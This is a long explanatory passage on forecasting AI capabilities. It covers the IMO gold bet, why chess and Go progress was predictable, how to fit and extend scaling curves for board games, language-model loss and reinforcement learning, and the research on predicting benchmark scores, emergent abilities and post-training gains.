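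Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but both men thought gold unlikely. He gave it a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, or about 1.1 to 1. Odds above 20 to 1 would require five independent results as favourable as this one, including this one.

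Even 2 to 1 is probably too strong, because the result tested Christiano's and Yudkowsky's guesses about a contest more than their theories of progress. Christiano pointed out in advance that automated theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate and had attracted little money, and his theory allowed for jumps in such a field. He also thought that he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods, and that neither had considered the question very carefully.

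He did say beforehand that a win would change his mind about other things, perhaps raising his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves extremely fast, from 30% to 50%. These are large changes given how little credit he would give his opponent for the result. They make sense if gold would mainly be evidence that he had been too confident about what AI could not do soon.

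The record before July 2025 doesn't clearly favour either account. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* notes that Google had scored 28 points in 2024, with more time and a more specialised system. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that AI systems were already performing at about the 2025 level before the contest. In May 2025, for instance, Google announced that Deep Think had solved a medium-hard problem from that year's US olympiad. This looks like steady progress from one year to the next, but it far exceeded what the OpenAI researcher who announced his company's result had expected in 2021. He recalled predicting that AI would reach only 30% on the much easier MATH benchmark by July 2025.

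### What made the games forecastable

Four properties of chess and Go made AI progress in them unusually easy to measure and extend. Their rules have stayed the same for centuries, players can be rated on the Elo scale, scoring is exact, and programs can practise without limit by playing against themselves. Adrien (2024) mentions the first two in explaining why chess suits research on the effects of AI. The table gives a rough judgement of how far other tasks share these properties.

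| Task | Exact scoring | Fixed rules | Unlimited practice | One measure of strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Proofs in a formal language | yes | yes | partly | no |
| Olympiad proofs in ordinary language | mostly | yes | partly | no |
| Code with automatic tests | partly | partly | partly | no |
| Research and long office projects | no | no | no | no |

Mathematics is most like chess and Go when a system writes proofs in a formal language, because a computer program can then check every step. Google's 2024 Olympiad system worked this way. The 2025 systems wrote in ordinary language, so people had to judge their proofs. Clear marking rules make human judging fairly reliable, but it is slower and more expensive than having a computer determine who won a game of Go.

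Coding with automatic tests looks similar to chess and Go, but the comparison is less reliable. In chess, the rules define winning, so a strange trick that produces checkmate is still a win. A program can pass its tests without doing what the user wanted, and a correct program can fail a faulty test, as happened in SWE-bench Verified. The rules for a working program also change as companies update the software it depends on. Test scores are therefore easier to forecast than the ability to write useful programs.

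Practice is limited even where answers can be checked exactly. When a Go program plays itself, its opponent improves with it, so each game is suitably challenging. A proof checker can confirm an answer but doesn't supply problems worth solving. AI systems can generate problems and tests for one another, which may fix much of this shortage, but someone still has to find out whether skill on those problems carries over to the ones people care about. In laboratory work, practice is also limited by how long experiments take.

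No single rating describes mathematical ability as well as Elo describes chess skill. In a comment on Christiano's post, a jury member from another mathematics contest argued that special-purpose methods could already handle most geometry problems. He thought a dedicated program might score 35 points on the 2015 Olympiad paper without coming close to solving the hardest combinatorics problem. Two systems with the same score could therefore perform very differently on next year's paper.

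Research and long office projects have none of these properties to a useful degree. People disagree about the quality of the result, the goal often changes during the work, and each attempt can take weeks. A trend line like the one for chess would have to rely on substitute tasks that a computer can score, and METR's results suggest that such tasks make AI systems look better than they are.

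## Fitting a scaling curve and extending it

Ken Thompson measured the value of search depth by having versions of Belle that differed only in depth play each other. Developers of neural networks use the same idea on a larger scale. They train a series of small systems, measure how performance depends on an input such as compute, and extend the curve to a system that nobody has built. One such experiment can supply hundreds of data points, whereas chess forecasters had to wait years for each new machine.

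### The procedure

1. Choose a measure of performance and one input to vary.
2. Train small systems over as wide a range of that input as the budget allows, ideally several factors of ten. Keep the other inputs plentiful so that they don't limit the results, and tune the training settings at each size.
3. Fit a curve to all the runs except the largest.
4. Use the curve to predict the largest runs, and compare the predictions with the results.
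5. If they agree, refit the curve to all the runs and extend it.

People often skip the fourth step, so here is an invented example of why it matters. A researcher trains four models, holds out the largest, and fits two curves to the other three. One is a power law in which the loss falls towards zero. The other adds a floor that the loss can't go below.

| Compute | Measured loss | Plain power law | Power law with a floor |
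|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.26 | 3.32 | 3.26 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.78 | 2.80 |
| 1,000 (held out) | 2.50 | 2.32 | 2.51 |
| 1,000,000 | not yet trained | 1.36 | 2.16 |

Both curves fit the first three runs well. The second passes through them exactly, but a curve with three adjustable constants can do this for almost any three points, so the exact fit is not evidence for it. Only the held-out run shows that the plain power law is wrong. Without that run, the researcher might have forecast a loss of 1.36 for the million-unit model.

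### Hex

In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones (2021) chose Hex for *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* because the board can be any size, so he could vary the problem's difficulty as well as the amount of compute.

He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning a game entirely through self-play and tree search. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the networks from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 copies at different stages of training and rated them by having each pair play 1,024 games. He set perfect play to 0 on the Elo scale, using as a reference MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. All the training took the equivalent of about 500 hours on one graphics processor.

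For each board size, Jones took the best rating that any network had reached with a given amount of training compute. These ratings start on a plateau at the level of random play, rise in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and flatten at perfect play. On the rising part, his fitted formula is

Elo = 510 × log10(C) − 430 × n − 4,400

where C is the number of calculations used in training and n is the width of the board. On a 9×9 board, 10^15 calculations give a rating of −620, which means an expected score of about 3% against a perfect player. Ten times as much compute raises the rating to −110 and the expected score to 35%. Perfect play takes about 1.6 × 10^16 calculations, and each extra row multiplies that by 10^(430/510), or about seven.

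Doubling the training compute adds 154 points, so a network with twice its opponent's training compute should score 71%, which Jones rounds to winning two thirds of the time. In Hex, this gain stayed roughly constant until the networks were close to perfect play, whereas in the Houdini 3 tests each doubling of search added less than the one before.

Jones then fitted the formula only to the smaller boards and used it to predict results on larger ones. The predictions were accurate, and the error shrank exponentially as he added board sizes to the fit. Predicting from small boards could save a lot of money, because he allowed the 9×9 runs up to 250 times as much compute as the 6×6 runs. Extending the formula to an 11×11 board suggests that perfect play would take 49 times as much compute as on 9×9. Jones couldn't have checked this prediction the same way, because MoHex doesn't play perfectly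 on boards that large.

A network can also use more compute while playing, by searching more positions before each move. Jones found that ten times as much training compute could replace about fifteen times as much playing compute. With ten times the training compute, a player that searches 60 positions per move could search only four and play equally well. The saving stops when the search is down to a single position. A forecast based on training compute should therefore also state how much compute the system will have when people use it.

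### Four more board games

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero players of Connect Four, where players line up four tokens, and Pentago, where they line up five and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. To isolate the effect of network size, they first trained networks of different sizes until compute no longer limited them. They then compared the best ratings reached with different amounts of compute. They repeated every training run six times because luck affects the result.

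To compare their results with scaling laws for language models, they converted each rating r into a playing strength, 10^(r/400). If the rating rises linearly with the logarithm of an input, the strength is a power law in that input, and its exponent is the points gained per tenfold increase divided by 400.

| | Connect Four | Pentago |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent for network size | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Exponent for training compute | 0.55 | 0.55 |
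| Rating gain from ten times the compute | 220 | 220 |

The exponents for Connect Four and Pentago are nearly the same, although Pentago allows up to 288 moves per turn and Connect Four at most seven. But Jones's results for Hex correspond to a compute exponent of about 1.3, more than twice as high. Neumann and Gros couldn't explain the difference, but suggested that it might come from the games or from the networks, since Jones varied the number of layers and they did not. A forecaster who used one game's exponent for another could be wrong by 300 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute.

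The two exponents also determine the best network size for a given amount of compute. Strength grows as N^0.88 with network size N and as C^0.55 with compute C, so the best size grows as C^(0.55/0.88), or C^0.625. With ten times the compute, the best network is about four times as large. Neumann and Gros extended this line to DeepMind's own AlphaZero and found that its network was up to a hundred times too small for the compute used to train it. They were cautious about this result because chess and Go are much larger games and DeepMind used a different kind of network. A small network also runs faster, which matters when each move has a time limit.

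In Connect Four and Pentago, the line flattened only when the players approached perfect play. But Neumann and Gros (2024) reported in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* that larger networks can also play worse. In checkers and Oware, a game in which players capture seeds from each other, ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware networks trained with other settings got higher ratings than the largest networks, so the largest ones had not reached perfect play.

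The likely cause is the way these games end. Connect Four players keep adding tokens, so late positions are extremely varied and each one is rare. In Oware and checkers, captures empty the board, and many different games end in the same few positions. These positions are therefore among the most common in the training data, although they are easy to play and matter little.

The larger Oware networks predicted the results of late positions better than the smaller ones, but they were worse at early positions. During training, the largest network's error on early positions fell and then rose, while its error on late positions kept falling. It had apparently learned the openings and then forgotten them. Forgetting doesn't fully explain the problem, because removing all the late positions from the training data didn't solve it, and the evidence from checkers is less clear.

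Someone who had trained only the smaller networks would have seen a steady upward line. A held-out run would have revealed the problem only if it was large enough.

### Loss in language models

Two papers made scaling curves a standard tool for language models. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* in 2022. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, as long as the other inputs don't limit it. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. (*Parameters* are the numbers inside a network that training adjusts, and *tokens* are words or fragments of words.) They fitted the formula

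L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For that model, N^0.34 is about 4,868 and D^0.28 is about 2,517, so

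L = 1.69 + 406.4/4,868 + 410.7/2,517 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

Chinchilla had about four times as many parameters as the largest models in the fit. OpenAI later used the same general approach to predict GPT-4's loss before training finished.

Developers can also use the formula to divide a compute budget. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. According to *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Kaplan and colleagues advised increasing model size faster than data as budgets grew. Hoffmann and colleagues instead advised doubling the data whenever the model doubles in size.

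Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Developers usually lower it gradually on a schedule, and a model does best if the rate has come down by the end of training. According to Neumann and Gros, Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the earlier exponents by matching the schedule better to each run.

Another part of the disagreement arose because Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers when they counted model size. These parameters make up a larger share of a small model than of a large one. Suppose they are half of a model with 10 million parameters and 5% of a model with a billion. The full count grows 100-fold between the two models, but the partial count grows 190-fold, so the best model size seems to rise faster than it really does. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal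 Scaling* (2025) mentions the omission in its account of attempts to reconcile the two papers.

Hoffmann and colleagues also made mistakes. They used three methods to estimate the best division of a budget, and the one based on the formula disagreed with the other two. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula. They found that the original paper had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical run. Hoffmann and colleagues had also averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them up. The averages were so small that they met the fitting program's stopping rule before it reached the best values.

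| For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | Published constants | Published constants, unrounded | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |

The two fits predict similar losses but recommend different ratios of training data to model size. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which for Chinchilla's budget means a model of about 37 billion parameters trained on 2.6 trillion tokens. The refit implies about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods and is the ratio they used, so the error didn't affect their main advice.

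The 37-billion-parameter model might have performed only slightly worse than Chinchilla. By the refitted formula, its loss would have been 1.979, compared with 1.974 for Chinchilla. Loss changes very little near the best division of a budget, so researchers can predict it well even when they are unsure what that division is.

The early stopping also made the fit look far too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and their own interval was roughly 50 times as wide.

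Fitting such a formula still involves some arbitrary choices. The standard method starts the search from 4,500 combinations of constants and keeps the best result, but *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that only rules of thumb determine the range and spacing of these starting points. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* nevertheless found that the advice to scale model size and data together held under various changes to the analysis.

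### Reinforcement learning on language models

After a model has learned from text, developers often train it further by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of response that succeeded. The usual measure is the *pass rate*, the share of answers that are correct. This share can't go above 1, so a formula for loss doesn't suit it.

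Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve instead:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of training, R0 is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling. M is the number of GPU-hours at which the model has made half its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

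For their largest test, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured its pass rate on 1,000 similar problems held out of training. They fitted the curve to the results up to 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. The later results followed the curve closely, and the fitted ceiling was 0.645. When they trained a smaller version of the setup three times, the fitted ceilings varied by up to 0.015, so they used an error margin of 0.02.

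The test was easier than it sounds. With the fitted values M = 10,909 and B = 1.70, the model had already made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours, and the curve predicted 98% by 100,000. The predicted rise in pass rate was at most 0.03, barely more than the error margin, so a forecast of no change would have done almost as well. The result is good evidence that training remained stable and levelled off where the curve predicted, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the ceiling from the steep part of the curve.

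A newer test gave mixed results. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps. They fitted its scores with the S-shaped curve and with a function that has no ceiling, a straight line against the logarithm of compute. They then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute used for the fit.

Up to step 200, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while a model trained on mathematics and code levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicted. A forecaster couldn't have known from the fitted data which would happen. Predictions were reliable for mathematics, the main subject of the training, but much less so for coding and planning. Scores on single benchmarks were also less predictable than the average. Khatri and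 colleagues had fitted their curves only to problems like those in training, so their results don't contradict these findings.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that models with a lower loss before reinforcement learning had higher pass rates after a given amount of it, and that models trained on more text improved faster. A forecaster may therefore be able to use a loss curve to estimate the starting point and slope of the reinforcement learning curve.

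For some tasks, the score doesn't rise smoothly enough to extrapolate. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* describes an earlier solution, which replaces each score with the smallest amount of training compute that can achieve it. This measure is smoother, but a forecaster then has to convert the result back into a score that people care about.

### How extended curves go wrong

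A curve fitted to too narrow a range of data can give the wrong ceiling. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law and an S-shaped curve to their largest run. With data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law put the ceiling at 1.0, a perfect score. When they left out everything before 5,000 hours, it dropped to 0.74. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 in both cases, and the real run levelled off near 0.65. The power law gave the right ceiling only when they fitted it to the late part of the run, which a forecaster wouldn't have. Refitting without the earliest points is an easy check, and a ceiling that moves as much as the power law's did shouldn't be used in a forecast.

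**The baseline is untuned.** Most training settings affect only how quickly a model approaches its performance ceiling. But one common reinforcement learning method has a setting that limits how strongly each update can favour a successful response, and Khatri and colleagues found that changing it moved the ceiling. A forecast made with a bad value for this setting would underestimate the method, and adding compute to the small runs would not reveal the mistake. Neumann and Gros deliberately left most of their settings untuned, so they warned readers to trust the existence of their power laws more than the exact exponents.

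In one of Khatri and colleagues' early comparisons, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the fitted curve's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in their final recipe, so its effect depends on the rest of the recipe. Allowing longer answers raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645 but slowed early progress. By the fitted curves, the model with shorter answers had made 79% of its total gain after 5,000 GPU-hours and the one with longer answers only 18%, so anyone comparing them at that point would probably have abandoned the recipe with the higher ceiling.

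For loss, better data can have a similar effect. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower for higher-quality text.

A recipe can also stop working as training continues. One widely used method became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as a growing share of the model's answers exceeded the length limit. Khatri and colleagues found that training usually broke down once 10 to 15% of answers were cut off, so that share is worth tracking alongside the score.

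**The floor or ceiling is wrong.** The published and refitted constants give predicted losses for Chinchilla that differ by only 0.03, but the gap is wider for larger models. With ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, or about 100 times the compute, the published constants give a loss of 1.81 and the refitted ones give 1.89. The first figure is slightly below 1.82, the refit's estimate of the lowest loss possible at any size. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of that estimate at 0.03, so even the better fit leaves real doubt about how much improvement remains.

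## Predicting scores on particular tasks from a scaling curve

Even with a perfect forecast of a model's loss, forecasters need a second curve to predict whether the model will pass an exam or write working code. This curve relates loss or compute to the score on a particular task. Such curves are much less regular than the curves for loss, and researchers disagree about how often they are good enough to extend.

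### Why success can jump while loss falls smoothly

Suppose a task has ten steps, a single mistake ruins the answer, and the model has the same chance of getting each step right. With 80% accuracy per step, it gets 0.8^10, or 11%, of the answers right. With 90% it gets 35%, and with 99% it gets 90%. Raising per-step accuracy from 90% to 99% is a slightly smaller improvement than raising it from 80% to 90%, but it adds more than twice as much to the success rate.

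The same arithmetic can turn a smooth power law in loss into a jump in task score. In an invented example, a task has ten steps, and every tenfold increase in compute halves the loss L on each step. The model gets one step right with probability e^(−L), so it gets all ten right with probability e^(−10L).

| Compute | Loss per step | Accuracy per step | Ten steps all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 41% | 0.01% |
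| 10 | 0.45 | 64% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.22 | 80% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 89% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 0.056 | 95% | 57% |
| 100,000 | 0.028 | 97% | 76% |

A researcher who gave each model 50 questions would probably see no correct answers from the first model, none or one from the second, and about 5, 16, 29 and 38 from the next four. The ability would seem to appear at 100 units of compute. If she marked each step separately, she would see accuracy rise from 41% to 64% between the first two models, and she could forecast the later models' results.

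Scores on multiple-choice tests are irregular for a different reason. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how a model's probabilities become a final mark, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. The loss on the right answer depends only on that answer's probability, but the mark also depends on whether any wrong option is more probable. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the best wrong option 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The remaining probability goes to words that aren't among the options. The larger model has a lower loss but gets the question wrong.

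The researchers calculated how closely scores on each question correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the right answer. The share fell to about 40% when the score compared that probability with those of the other options, and fell further when answers were simply marked right or wrong. Replacing right-or-wrong marks with Brier scores, which have no sharp threshold, didn't restore the correlation. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change. This is hardest for a single question, because some of the random variation cancels out in an average over a whole benchmark.

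### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described *emergent abilities*, which appear only in larger models, while models below a certain size perform near chance on the same tasks. If abilities arrive this way, tests of small models give no warning of them. A year later Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" that such jumps can come from researchers' choices, such as all-or-nothing marking and tests with too few questions to detect a low success rate.

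Later work supports part of each position. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the literature that well-chosen metrics remove some, but not all, of the irregularity. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) likewise cites research in which some jumps remained "stubbornly emergent". Nobody has established what share of the jumps reported in 2022 would remain under better measurement.

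For someone who needs the whole answer to be right, the jump is real whichever metric the forecaster uses. In the ten-step example, the success rate rises from 1% to 33% with a hundred times the compute. A smoother metric is useful because it shows progress early, but the forecaster then has to convert her prediction back into the score that matters.

Researchers have also found that loss predicts task scores better than model size does. Models of different sizes tend to have the same abilities if they reach the same loss, at least when they learned from the same data. A forecaster can therefore use one number in place of both the size of the model and the length of its training. But this relationship doesn't give the score at a loss that no model has yet reached. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) report that one group claims task performance becomes predictable only after the loss falls below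 a certain threshold. A forecaster whose models all have losses above that threshold would have no useful scores to fit a curve to.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known advance predictions are in *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from smaller models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute.

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a benchmark on which models write short programs that automatic tests check. These forecasts were based on smaller models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the pass rates on individual problems and fitted a power law to that average. It left out the 15 hardest problems and grouped the others by difficulty. The forecasts were mostly good, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

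Leaving out the hardest problems made the forecast possible, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm and a very low one takes very many attempts to measure. But it also meant that OpenAI didn't test the method on the problems where a sudden new ability would have been most surprising. The average of the logarithms also differs from the ordinary benchmark score, which is the average pass rate. If a model passes one problem 1% of the time and another 100% of the time, its average pass rate is 50.5%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of only 10%.

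In the report's third example, the trend changed direction. The task, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model can judge if a bet was worth taking. Suppose a man accepts a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20, and he wins. The bet was still bad, because its expected value was -$88. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model first sees several solved examples in which good bets won and bad bets lost. A model could learn from them to judge a bet by its result.

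On Hindsight Neglect, larger models did worse than smaller ones until GPT-4, which did much better. Someone who had extended the earlier trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse still, though OpenAI doesn't report a forecast for this task. One possible explanation for the reversal is that moderately capable models were good enough to pick up the misleading pattern and GPT-4 was good enough to disregard it.

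### Two stages or one

Many forecasts of task scores have two stages. The researcher first fits a curve to predict loss from compute, often the loss on the benchmark's correct answers rather than on general text. She then fits a second curve, usually S-shaped, to predict the score from that loss. Meta used this approach for its Llama 3 models.

An error in the first stage carries over into the second. In the ten-step example, the model with 10,000 units of compute has a loss of 0.056 per step and a success rate of 57%. If the forecaster predicts a loss of 0.066, she will expect a success rate of 52%, even if her second curve is perfect.

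The first stage can be less reliable than it looks when the curve is fitted to small models. Lourie and colleagues (2026) fitted loss curves to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they couldn't find a usable curve. With 64 combinations the curve was visible but predicted poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models are much more sensitive to their settings than large ones, so tuning them badly distorts the apparent benefit of scale.

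Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the intermediate loss and fitted the score directly to compute:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, Q is instead the model's gain over random guessing divided by the gain a perfect score would give. If guessing gives 25% and the model scores 55%, then Q is (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.40, and −ln Q is 0.92. If α is 0.3, ten times the compute halves −ln Q to 0.46. Q then rises to 0.63, a score of 72%.

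The ten-step example follows the same formula because the negative logarithm of its success rate is ten times a loss that falls as a power law. That may help explain why the formula can produce an S-shaped curve with only two constants, but Krajewski and colleagues don't claim to know why it works on real benchmarks.

They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the formula to the smaller runs and used it to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times the compute of the largest of these. The predictions were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points, but the error varied from 0.5 points on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 points on GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

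In a direct comparison, their formula had an average relative error of 2.0%, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-stage method. In the paper's benchmark-by-benchmark results, the same formula has an average relative error of 4.7%, so the ranking is more certain than the size of the gap. The researchers also implemented the two-stage method themselves, and a specialist in it might have done better.

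### Learning from earlier runs and written solutions

A forecaster can also train a neural network to predict scores instead of choosing a formula. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this for language models in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, using data from 144 earlier runs, with 66 tasks for each run. The network predicts how a new model's scores will develop from the scores so far and the probabilities that the model gives to 256,000 individual words of ordinary text. These probabilities contain information that an average loss omits, because two models with the same average may predict different words poorly.

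The network received the first 20% of each test run and predicted scores over the other 80%. Its mean absolute error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve relating score to loss. The comparison favored the S-shaped curve in one respect, because Hu and colleagues gave it the true later loss instead of a forecast. But the network also used the run's early scores on each task, which the S-shaped curve did not, and that probably accounts for much of the difference. A version of the network that used only the early scores, without loss, still beat the S-shaped curve on nine of the ten main groups of tasks.

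The network also gave a range for each forecast. The ranges that should have contained 80% of the results contained 77.6%, so they were only slightly too narrow.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) look for signs of ability in models that can't yet solve a problem. They give the model an expert's written solution and measure how well it predicts each next word. One measure is how often the expert's word is among the model's five most likely choices, with some words weighted more than others. A model may fail to find the decisive step in a proof but still rate it as likely after reading the steps before it.

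The researchers calculated 80 such measures and, for each benchmark, chose the one that was easiest to extrapolate within the early part of training. They then used the first 80,000 training steps of a 7-billion-parameter model to predict its scores after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The typical error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for predictions from loss and 5.5 for predictions from compute.

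This average depends heavily on a few tasks. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the new method missed by 0.3 points and the other two by about 10. But it had the smallest error on only five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA it missed by 6.9 points, while the prediction from compute was almost exact. Each figure comes from one final score of one model, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Patel and colleagues also showed that their measures can be extrapolated smoothly on hard reasoning benchmarks, but they didn't test whether doing so predicts the scores themselves accurately.

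| Method | What it predicted | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct formula (Krajewski and colleagues) | runs with up to 6.7 times the compute | 1.5 |
| Two stages, S-shaped second curve | the same runs | 4.7 |
| Trained network (Hu and colleagues) | last 80% of a run from the first 20% | 2.0 |
| S-shaped curve, given the true loss | the same runs | 3.6 |
| Expert solutions (Patel and colleagues) | the same run after 18 times the training | 2.4 |
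| Loss alone | the same run | 5.9 |
| Compute alone | the same run | 5.5 |

The errors are comparable only within each of the three tests. The 1.5 points for the direct formula come from the comparison with the two-stage method, and the last three rows use a measure that gives extra weight to large misses. Predicting the rest of a run is also easier than predicting a larger model's scores, because the model, its data and its settings stay the same. Of these three papers, only Krajewski and colleagues' tested whether small models can be used to predict the scores of larger ones.

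### How often task curves are regular

Lourie and colleagues reached a much less encouraging conclusion in their 2025 paper. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no trend.

The researchers counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They sorted the tasks by the shape of their curves, without a numerical cut-off, and didn't hold out larger models to see whether the curves predicted their scores. Some of the 28 unpredictable tasks followed an S-shaped curve, which a forecaster might have been able to extend with a different formula, and some of the 18 predictable tasks might have failed a test on larger models. Later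 papers cite this result as evidence that only a minority of task curves extrapolate reliably, which isn't quite what it measured.

The paper's comparison of two studies is stronger evidence of a problem. Both studies tested models on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions. Scores rose and fell in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. The studies used different models, prompts and numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, while the other covered a wider range and found one. A forecaster therefore has to check whether CommonsenseQA scores are predictable for her own models and version of the test, rather than rely on a published result.

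This is compatible with the small errors Krajewski and colleagues found. They used twelve popular benchmarks, one family of models and, for their main results, one mixture of training data. Their formula allowed S-shaped curves, and they fitted it only to scores at least five points above chance. They say that fits can be unreliable below an amount of compute that differs from task to task, and that mixed collections of tasks may show sudden steps. When they trained models on general web text alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance, but scores on several other benchmarks still followed the formula.

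So the 39% is closer to an estimate of how often a forecaster will find a regular curve if she picks an established task without checking it first. The errors of about two points show how well she can do after choosing suitable tasks and keeping everything else the same. Neither figure measures how reliable a forecast would be for a new kind of task that every current model fails.

### What post-training does to the forecast

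Most of these methods predict the scores of models that have only learned from text. *Post-training*, which includes reinforcement learning and training to follow instructions, can raise those scores a great deal without changing the compute used for the initial training. Two products built from the same base model may therefore score very differently at the same point on the compute axis.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by forecasting what developers can achieve with good post-training. For each amount of initial training compute, it estimated the score that only 2% of post-trained models exceed. It used results from about 7,000 models on six benchmarks and fitted an S-shaped boundary for each benchmark. With 10^24 calculations of initial training, the boundary is 83% on IFEval, which tests whether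 models follow instructions, and 54% on the hardest level of MATH.

To test whether the boundaries last, they were fitted to the models of one period and checked against those of the next, usually about three months later. If a boundary holds, 98% of the newer models should fall below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of this. A boundary drawn far too high would also pass, since every model would fall below it, but a second measure that penalises such boundaries was stable too. All the newer models were within the range of compute used for the fit, so the test shows that the boundaries held over time, but not that they extend to larger training runs.

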